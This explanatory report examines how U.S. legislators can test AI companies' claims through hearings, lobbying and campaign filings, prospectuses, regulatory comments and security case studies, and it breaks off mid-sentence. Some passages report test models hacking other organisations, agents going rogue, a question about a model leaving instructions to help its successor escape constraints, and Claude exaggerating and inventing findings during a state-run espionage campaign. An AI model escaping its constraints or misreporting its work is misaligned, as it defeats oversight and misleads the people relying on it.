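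Leach marked short passages, grouped them, and noted which shared understandings of AI they expressed. Three themes came up often: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building AI that carries American values. Leach argues that industry witnesses promoted these ideas and senators took them up, often without the witnesses' caveats. For example, Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the next hearing, in July, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

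Senators seem to have dropped some qualifications, but the order of events doesn't suggest that they learned these themes from the witnesses. Blumenthal mentioned the promise of curing cancer when he opened the first hearing, before Altman spoke. Leach quotes Dally on the genie and then Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor", but Booker used it in May and Dally in September. Senators could have picked up these ideas from companies earlier, in private meetings or the press, but the hearing transcripts can't show that.

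The largest claim about benefits came from outside the companies. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, estimated the technology's cash value at $14 quadrillion or more.

Leach was also the only coder, and another reader might have found different themes in the same passages. The study has no counts of how often each type of witness expressed each theme, so it can't show whether companies expressed any of them more often than professors did.

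Leach is openly critical of the industry, arguing that AI models copy rather than learn and calling companies' claims "AI hype". This view affects how Leach interprets the testimony. When Altman asked senators not to hold back smaller companies and open-source developers, Leach treated this as an appeal to the American dream, while a more sympathetic reader might have seen a warning about regulatory capture. The study is therefore more useful as a collection of arguments, with quotations that anyone can check, than as a measure of companies' influence. Leach is right that these arguments are mostly about the future, which made them hard for senators to test at a hearing.

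### The August 2026 letters

In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had hacked other organisations. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking for immediate public hearings (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath about what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They also asked to hear from independent experts.

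Greg Casar's office sent letters to the two companies on the same day. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 29 members had signed the letter to OpenAI. One of the 23 questions was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. This is a much better question than whether AI is dangerous, because it concerns a specific event that OpenAI could look for in its own logs.

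But the members couldn't make anyone answer the letter. The minority party in the House can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena, and it can invite witnesses only to hearings the majority has scheduled. The federal law against false statements covers even unsworn answers to an investigation that a congressional committee has authorised, but probably not answers to a letter from members acting on their own. OpenAI could reply in private or leave out whatever it liked.

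Johnson and the Republican committee chairs could decide whether to hold hearings. Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive, according to Stanciuc. By mid-September he was talking about a "partnership" with AI companies, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

### OpenAI changes its advice again

Altman told reporters in late July that he supported federal AI legislation (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, 2026). On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). OpenAI also backed a measure that would require independent audits (CBS News,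 *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

New evidence explains this change better than it explains the one in 2025. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reported that OpenAI was worried that AI could speed up its own development, and that the announcement followed incidents in which some of OpenAI's agents went rogue. Altman had opposed approvals in June, before OpenAI disclosed those incidents. OpenAI's reason was also awkward for a company to give, though not very damaging, since the incidents were already public.

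The incidents had also changed the politics by prompting demands for hearings and rules. But PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, so OpenAI wasn't just telling those in power what they wanted to hear, as it may have done in 2025. That makes its request look more independent, but the request was also less risky for OpenAI because a strict law was unlikely to pass.

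It is also unclear how strict a law OpenAI wanted. An "evaluation gate" could mean that a model must pass a government test before release, which is close to the approval that Altman opposed in June. It could also mean only that somebody must test the model first. Gold and Wu reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared those talks would let the industry police itself. A legislator who wanted to know whether OpenAI had changed its mind could ask whether it would accept a regulator with the power to block a release.

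### Calls for a slowdown

Both companies also said they would slow down. Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its pace by early September, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, described to Fortune (2026) as a good first step, though he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Later that month, Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. On 15 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman had promised OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, adding that pacing was not the same as stopping.

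Promises like Altman's are hard to check, because outsiders don't know how fast the company would have gone otherwise. The White House accord that month was voluntary, so a company can abandon it if it becomes too expensive. Anthropic had recently weakened one of its own voluntary commitments. It had promised to pause automatically if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to pause only if it judges that it is leading the race and that the risk is "material", according to Mentat, a website summarising a report in Time.

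### Was Anthropic's training delay a costly signal?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

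Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees away from work on making models more capable, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

There is a good case that this was a costly signal. Six weeks is a long time when rivals haven't promised to wait. If the model comes out six weeks later as a result, Anthropic will lose six weeks of sales, and some customers may go elsewhere. The staff moves would be hard to fake, because more than 100 people know whether they happened. If Amodei had wanted only publicity for his views on regulation, he could have published the essay and started training on time.

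One argument against giving Anthropic credit for the delay is that outsiders can't confirm it would have been ready to train by the November start date. If its chips were late or its data unfinished, it would have had to wait anyway, and caution would have been a more flattering explanation. The delay also doesn't affect any product Anthropic already sells.

The timing also helped the company. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the delay 11 days later. If the news had come before the offering and lowered the share price by 1%, the company would have raised about $810 million less. Because it came afterwards, the new shareholders bore the risk of a price drop instead of Anthropic.

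Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. That is a strong reason to doubt that the delay makes the public much safer, but a weaker reason to doubt the signal, which depends on how much Anthropic gives up. If dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon because other companies keep going, Anthropic still gives up the full six weeks, but it gives up very little if the reason is that its own research continues and makes up the lost time.

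Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic sincerely believes it needs more time for safety. A company that believed this might announce a safety delay with probability 0.5, and one that didn't might do so with probability 0.2, for publicity or to hide another reason for the delay. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, so an announcement should raise the legislator's estimate to about 71%. If a chip shortage turned out to have forced either kind of company to wait, the ratio would be close to 1 and the estimate should barely change.

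The announcement came in an essay in which Amodei also asked Congress for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". He also wanted the government to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. But he called a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first.

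Anthropic could apply some of these proposals to itself before any law passes. For example, it could promise not to begin the January training run until an independent evaluator had confirmed that specific security improvements were in place. This promise would delay Anthropic longer if its security was poor.

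## What do lobbying reports, prospectuses and regulatory comments show?

Legislators can compare a company's testimony with other documents that American law requires, as long as they know what each one leaves out. Companies must report their lobbying, many political groups must report their donors, and a company selling shares to the public must describe its risks.

### What a lobbying report contains

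A company with its own lobbyists must report to Congress every three months if it spends more than a small amount on lobbying. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), the company estimates its total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, including staff time, outside lobbying firms and the share of its trade association dues that pays for lobbying. It also lists the issues and bills its lobbyists worked on, the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted, and the lobbyists' names.

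The form doesn't require a company to report whether it supported or opposed a bill, or what its lobbyists said. It requires only one spending total, so readers can't tell how much the company spent on a safety bill and how much on a government contract. The total can leave out the cost of placing advertisements that urge voters to write to Congress. Some companies instead use tax-law definitions, which include state lobbying and campaigns aimed at the public, so two companies' totals may not cover the same activities.

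Lobbying reports omit the names of some of the most influential people. The law defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who flies in to meet a senator rarely reaches that 20%, so the company counts the cost of the trip as lobbying spending but doesn't name the executive. A former official who plans the company's strategy but never contacts anyone in government also goes unnamed.

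Outside the White House, lobbying disclosure rules mostly cover contacts with political appointees and senior military officers, so a company could spend weeks persuading the career scientists who test its models without reporting a lobbying contact.

### Anthropic's report for spring 2026

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June names seven lobbyists and 12 numbered bills. The lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

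Some of this matches what Anthropic has said in public. Jack Clark asked a House committee in June 2025 for tighter controls on chip exports, and the report lists two bills, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, as "matters related to Export Controls." But according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself in June, which took its models offline and led to hurried negotiations. The phrase could therefore refer to tighter limits on other companies' chips, looser limits on Anthropic's models, or both.

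Dario Amodei also said in June of that year that the government should be able to block dangerous models. The closest entries in the lobbying report are "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" and "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". A lobbyist could have written either entry after asking for a stricter law or a weaker one. The report gives no reason to think Anthropic contradicted Amodei in private, but it also doesn't confirm that the company's lobbyists repeated his request.

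The report also lists defence procurement, supply-chain risk and acceptable-use policy, which a hearing on AI safety might never reach. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about these subjects. A legislator who hears Anthropic warn about military uses of AI should know that it was also lobbying over its own position as a military supplier.

Comparing two quarterly lobbying reports reveals more than reading one. Anthropic's first-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists only three numbered bills and no contacts with Commerce or Treasury. It also gives previous government jobs for three of the seven lobbyists. One was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another worked at the Defense Department until the same month. The second-quarter report names the same seven people but omits the previous jobs.

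Henshall (2024) reported in *Time* that technology companies often sounded cooperative about regulation in public but asked for permissive or voluntary rules in private. Lobbying reports can't show whether this is true, because they would look the same either way. A committee member could settle the question for a particular bill by asking the witness for any changes to the text that the company's lobbyists had requested.

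### How much the companies spent

Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and a list in Tech Oversight's *653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026) give first-quarter spending. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's third-quarter figure.

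| Federal lobbying in 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6m | $1.97m | in the combined figure |
| OpenAI | $1.0m | $1.2m | in the combined figure |
| Nvidia | $1.3m | $1.25m | in the combined figure |
| These three combined | $3.9m | $4.4m | published as $7.5m, probably nearer $5.4m |
| Meta | $7.1m | $5.99m | $5.9m |

Meta's totals are the largest, but they include lobbying on children's online safety, privacy and energy, so they don't show that Meta spends more than Anthropic on AI safety rules. Growth in spending is easier to interpret. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later.

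The $7.5 million figure comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia spent 23% more in the third quarter than in the second. That would put their second-quarter spending at about $6.1 million, but the amounts reported in the press total $4.4 million.

The gap goes back further than one quarter. The article puts the three companies' spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million. LegiList, a website that copies official filings, shows Anthropic reporting $720,000 for 2024. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Nvidia's spending at about $640,000 that year and $4.9 million in 2025. Those amounts, plus about $1.8 million for OpenAI in 2024, about $6 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together in 2025, and spending in the first half of 2026, come to roughly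 $22 million. Even with the full $7.5 million for the third quarter, the total is only about $30 million.

The most likely explanation is double counting. Suppose a company spends $700,000 on its own lobbying staff and pays an outside firm $300,000. The company must report $1 million, because its total has to include "all payments to retained lobby firms". The outside firm also files a report, showing the $300,000 as income from that client. Anyone who searches for the client's name and adds up every report will get $1.3 million.

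Anthropic's filings could easily lead someone to count the same money twice. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* shows that an outside firm, Aquia Group, reported $240,000 from Anthropic across four filings, which Anthropic's own totals should already include. Double counting would explain the whole second-quarter gap only if outside firms received about $1.7 million of the three companies' $4.4 million. That is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the article counted the money twice.

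Late filings are a weaker explanation. *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026), by Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, put spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $41 million for the first half of 2026. After one more filing, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day* (2026) raised this to $41.8 million. The correction was only about 2%, and the total covered many more organisations.

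If outside firms receive a steady share of the money, double counting inflates each quarter by the same proportion, and the 23% growth rate is still right. Growth of 23% from $4.4 million gives about $5.4 million for the third quarter. The companies' lobbying probably rose quickly, but from a lower level than the article suggests.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their backers spend far more on elections than on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that they had given over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 midterms. Some of these groups were super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't donate to candidates. Others don't disclose their donors, so election filings leave out some of the money.

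Anthropic had given $40 million to the group Public First Action by September, including $20 million in late July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is more than 11 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Leading the Future is an opposing super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Groups tied to Anthropic put about $10 million behind Alex Bores, a state legislator who lost a Democratic primary in New York, while Leading the Future attacked him.

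A legislator looking up Anthropic's political gifts could easily confuse the $40 million, which came from the company, with the money from AnthroPAC, which its employees fund. Anthropic set up AnthroPAC in April 2026, and it gives to candidates from both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) explains that employees contribute voluntarily and can give at most $5,000 a year each.

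These gifts are some evidence about what the companies want. A company might praise a strict bill because it expects the bill to fail, but it would have little reason to spend $40 million electing people who might pass the bill. Anthropic's spending makes it less likely that the company is bluffing, though it doesn't show why Anthropic wants the rules.

The $40 million is also a large exception to a common description of the industry's spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which may be true of most of it. OpenAI's position is harder to infer from Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future, because they are his own. By September OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules while its president was funding a group that had attacked a supporter of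 regulation. A senator could reasonably ask Altman whether the request to Congress or Brockman's funding reflected the company's position.

### What a company tells investors

Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before it went public in November 2026. A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and main risks to people who might buy its shares. Buyers can sue the company over an important false statement or a misleading omission in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. A prosecutor who accuses a witness of lying to Congress, by contrast, has to prove that the witness knew the statement was false.

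The sums at stake also differ greatly. If a false statement had raised the share price by 10% when Anthropic raised about $81 billion, buyers could have lost roughly $8 billion when the truth came out. Congress has no comparable way to make a company pay for the harm caused by a law based on bad testimony.

Legislators should not always trust the prospectus over the testimony when the two differ. A company can get into trouble for leaving a risk out of a prospectus but rarely for including one, so its lawyers tend to warn about everything. Suppose they would mention a certain danger with probability 0.95 if it was serious and 0.85 if it was remote. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the warning should hardly change anybody's mind about how serious the danger is.

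Amodei told senators in 2023 that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks. If Anthropic repeats that warning to investors, the repetition adds little to his testimony, because such a warning protects the company from lawsuits. A chief executive risks little by telling a committee that the company's safeguards are strong, but the company's lawyers have good reason to delete the same claim from a prospectus. Legislators should therefore look for reassurances that the company gave to Congress but not to investors, and ask why it left them out.

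How a prospectus describes past events also matters. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for presenting privacy failures as a risk after it had already discovered one. By August 2026 Anthropic had disclosed that models it was testing had hacked other organisations. A prospectus that described such hacking only as a possibility would have exposed the company to a similar lawsuit. Specific statements about past incidents are therefore the most useful part of a prospectus for checking testimony. A committee could compare the dates, causes and numbers of incidents in the two accounts much more easily than it could compare two general warnings.

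The prospectus could also help test Anthropic's explanation for its training delay. A committee could ask when the company decided to wait, and whether it had already warned investors of some other cause, such as a chip shortage.

### Comments on proposed rules

Companies can also influence agencies through written comments on draft rules. In 2010, the law professor Wendy Wagner described one way of doing this, which she called "information capture". An agency must consider the comments it receives, and a court may overturn its rule if it ignores an important objection, but companies face no penalty for sending too much. A company with a large staff of engineers and lawyers can send so much technical material that officials can't sort through it and smaller groups give up.

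Comments may also come too late to matter. In 2011, Wagner and two colleagues studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had about 84 informal contacts per rule with the Environmental Protection Agency before the agency published a draft, while public interest groups had less than one. Much of a rule's content may therefore be settled before the comment period opens.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 dockets (files for proposed rules or requests for information) from 10 federal agencies, then removed short attachments, near-identical mass mailings and other material, leaving 2,664. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited. It performed well compared with human annotations but made some mistakes.

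Businesses turned out to cite relatively little. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. For comments of equal length, the other organisations cited more:

| Type of commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times |
| Governments | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
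| Individuals | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may leave formal legal arguments to their associations.

This is some evidence against the idea that companies are overwhelming AI regulators with research. If anything, officials may have too little to check. But a citation count is a poor measure of overload, because a company can fill a long comment with technical claims without citing any research. Tran and colleagues also removed spreadsheets and attached reports, where a company might put its own data. Their business category includes any business that commented, so the results may not hold for frontier developers such as OpenAI.

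About 56% of the 779 commenters counted in this part of the study cited their own work at least once. After adjusting for multiple comparisons, the study found no reliable difference between types of commenter in whether they did so. A group of 38 commenters made 55% of all the self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

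The paper nonetheless says in its discussion that businesses "most often refer to their own research", but its table shows that universities did so more. Universities' own research made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. Businesses stand out instead for how often the research of their own that they cited was a preprint, a paper released before peer review. This was true of about 64% of their self-citations, compared with 39% for universities. The study may have missed some self-citations by businesses because it was less able to identify who wrote websites. That is a reason for caution about the comparison, but it isn't evidence for the paper's claim.

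The discussion also goes too far in saying that businesses cited significantly less of every type of evidence than all other groups except individuals. Universities cited far more research than businesses, but the study found no significant difference between them in their use of government or legal sources. Citation counts also can't show whether companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" are a delaying tactic, as the paper suggests they may be. Companies do look inconsistent, though, when they ask for evidence and supply so little.

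Preprints aren't in themselves a sign of bad evidence. They made up 42% of research citations, with no reliable difference between types of commenter, and 44% of them later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. AI research moves quickly, so an official who ignored preprints would miss much of the newest work. But an official reading a company's preprint about its own safeguards can't rely on an independent author or a reviewer, and should ask for the data.

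### Disclosure at the hearing itself

The House of Representatives' "Truth in Testimony" rule is meant to reveal witnesses' interests. A witness from outside government must provide a CV and list any federal grants or contracts related to the hearing that they or the organisation they represent received in the past three years. They must also list related payments from foreign governments, and say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The committee posts these disclosures online, normally a day before the hearing.

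The form would reveal Anthropic's Pentagon contract if the contract was relevant to the hearing. But it doesn't require witnesses to disclose shares, lobbying, campaign donations or payments from American companies. A professor whose laboratory is funded by an AI developer could therefore fill it in truthfully without mentioning the developer, unless the professor also held a position there. The rule also doesn't apply to the Senate, where Altman testified in 2023 and 2025.

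An experiment suggests that adding these interests to the form could backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each guesser got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers benefited from high guesses learned about this conflict of interest.

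Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about $20 when the conflict was secret and $24 when it was disclosed. Disclosure led the guessers to discount the advice by less than an extra $3, which was not enough to offset the advisers' $4 increase. Disclosure left the guessers with less money and the advisers with more.

The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount what they said, as the firm does in Crawford and Sobel's model. They may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. Altman admitted to senators in 2025 that he was speaking partly in his company's interest. The admission was welcome, but the experiment suggests that such candour doesn't make the rest of a witness's testimony safer to believe.

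Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that it reduced bias when the people receiving advice could punish the adviser. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could avoid a conflict, having to disclose it led many of them to avoid it, and their advice improved. The second remedy is of little use with a chief executive, who can't avoid having a stake in the company, but it could work for professors deciding whether to take a developer's money.

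Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In experiments published in 2013, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow it because rejecting it would have implied that the adviser was biased. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. A committee could therefore have its own staff, rather than the witness, describe the witness's financial interests to members before the hearing.

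## What happened when AI companies' security claims were checked?

Lobbying reports and prospectuses can show what a company wants, but someone outside the company has to check whether its safety claims are true. Security claims are easier to check than most because prosecutors investigate smuggling, hacked companies keep their own logs, and a government institute can build a network for a model to attack. In five cases since 2025, outsiders have had at least some chance to check a company's security claims. The companies were mostly right about the basic facts, but those facts often gave little support to the policies they wanted.

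### Anthropic, Nvidia and the smuggled chips

On 30 April 2025, Anthropic published *Securing America's compute advantage*, its advice to the Commerce Department on the "diffusion rule", which would limit exports of advanced AI chips to much of the world. The paper accused China of running "sophisticated smuggling operations" and put the value of the chips in known cases at hundreds of millions of dollars. It said smugglers had hidden processors in fake pregnancy bellies and packed graphics chips with live lobsters.

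Tighter controls would have held back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Nvidia sales. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics", Fortune reported. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying on 17 May, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He also pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. By then, President Trump had decided to cancel the diffusion rule.

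Anthropic's strange smuggling stories were true, but they were poor evidence of AI chip smuggling. TechSpot reported that Hong Kong customs officers had arrested two people in 2023 with 70 "computer display cards" and 617 pounds of lobsters. The woman who wore a false belly was carrying 202 Intel processors, which are ordinary computer chips. Anthropic accurately called these "processors", but many readers would have assumed they were AI chips.

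Huang's point about weight was also true but misleading, because smugglers were moving older, smaller products. In December 2025, the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The scheme was therefore still running, or had only just stopped, when Huang said there was no evidence of one. Prosecutors charged two other men, who pleaded not guilty.

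In March 2026, prosecutors brought a larger case, charging a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Converge Digest, they allege that about $510 million of this equipment went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, almost exactly the weeks of the quarrel. These are only allegations, and Supermicro is not a defendant.

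Huang may have believed what he said. The Supermicro defendants allegedly used thousands of dummy servers and staged inspections to fool the people checking on them. After a further indictment in 2026, Nvidia told CRN that its checks had worked, because the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*), but a smuggler can buy from someone else. Nvidia knows a lot about its own sales and much less about what happens to a chip after it has been resold two or three times. Even if Huang was honest, he was a weak witness on where resold chips end up, and he had little reason to find out.

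Hsu's guilty plea supports Anthropic's proposal for more enforcement funding better than its proposal to lower the number of chips that buyers in a middle tier of countries could get without a licence. That limit was then about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million. In the case announced with Hsu's plea, the buyers allegedly pretended that the chips were for American customers, or for countries that needed no licence, and sent them through warehouses in the United States. More inspectors might have caught the buyers, but a lower limit abroad would have made no difference to a purchase that looked American.

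On the day the government announced the smuggling ring, it also said it would allow sales of the H200 to China, according to The Wire China. It didn't take the case as a reason for stricter rules. Opponents of export controls can even use the guilty plea as evidence that the controls don't work. Anthropic was right that smuggling was a serious problem, but a legislator could accept this and still reject the diffusion rule.

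### The spying campaign that AI mostly ran

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

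The spies' use of Claude was embarrassing for Anthropic, which makes the basic story more believable. But the report also supported Anthropic's warnings about China, and in it the company recommended its own product, arguing that the abilities the attackers had used made Claude crucial for defence.

Outside security researchers had two main complaints. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same attackers in their own systems. Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Beaumont's complaint is more useful to a legislator because it identifies evidence that Anthropic could have released.

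Anthropic first said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The original rate was hundreds of times too high. Anthropic kept the 80–90% estimate. The following month, one of its researchers, Logan Graham, testified about the campaign to House subcommittees.

That estimate would be hard to check even with the full logs, because it depends on what counts as work. Suppose the AI does 90 of a campaign's 100 steps, mostly routine searching, and people do the other 10, including choosing the victim and deciding what to steal. The AI has done 90% of the steps but made few of the most important decisions.

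Later tests make the story plausible but don't confirm the number. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average, and Anthropic released that model after the spying campaign. The older Claude model that the spies used would therefore probably have needed help with the hard parts, and Anthropic says it got some. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, which was unlikely to help it market Claude.

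The dispute quickly turned to regulation. When Senator Chris Murphy cited the report as a reason to regulate AI urgently, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing Murphy. LeCun had a stake too, since Meta had released open models that strict rules might have restricted. Neither man could check the logs. An unchecked claim can also come to look well established because people keep repeating it. By July 2026, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) was citing the campaign as one sign that Congress should act. It cited press coverage and got the campaign's name wrong, using the initials of a Google security team.

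### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers so that it responds similarly. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still copying American models in this way. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

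American developers of closed models gain from this accusation, because it makes cheap Chinese competitors look illegitimate and strengthens the case for restricting them. They also hold most of the evidence. Anthropic's logs can show how many questions each account asked, but connecting an account to a particular Chinese company takes further investigation. Only the Chinese developer knows whether it trained on the answers and how much its model improved as a result.

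On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies backed the accusation. The Next Web reported that their advisory accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Anthropic had used the same phrase in February. The advisory was important new evidence if the agencies had their own intelligence, but it added much less if they relied mainly on what American companies had told them, because companies with the same incentive are not independent sources. A committee with access to classified briefings could ask the agencies what they relied on.

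Reuters reported in November 2026 that, according to an unnamed US official, Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, which isn't a denial that their companies use it.

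The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed, at least in hacking. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that two recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute measured the gap but not its cause, and it warned that open models might not match the more recent jumps by American models.

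Blocking the accounts would partly test whether distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed. If it is, the gap should widen again over the following months. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because chips, talent and published research also affect the gap, and a determined company would look for new accounts.

Even a clear answer wouldn't settle what to do. Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because copying on a large scale also takes advanced chips. Someone else could argue that chips matter less than they seemed to if a company can catch up by querying a competitor's model. In April 2025, Anthropic had attributed the progress of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek to chips they obtained before export controls began. Distillation and those earlier chips could both be part of the explanation. But when a company changes its explanation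 and keeps recommending the same policy, a legislator should ask what evidence would count against that policy.

### How well can the models hack?

In September 2026, OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own safety framework. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, explained that the rating is for models that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

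This warning had some drawbacks for OpenAI. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access, and a lower rating would have made both harder to justify. But a "Critical" rating also makes the model more attractive to security firms, which want a model that is good at hacking so they can find their own weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI offers approved firms a more permissive version.

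Few outsiders could check the rating, because public versions of the models often refuse to help with hacking. The AI Security Institute could, because it had versions without those safeguards. It had already tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April:

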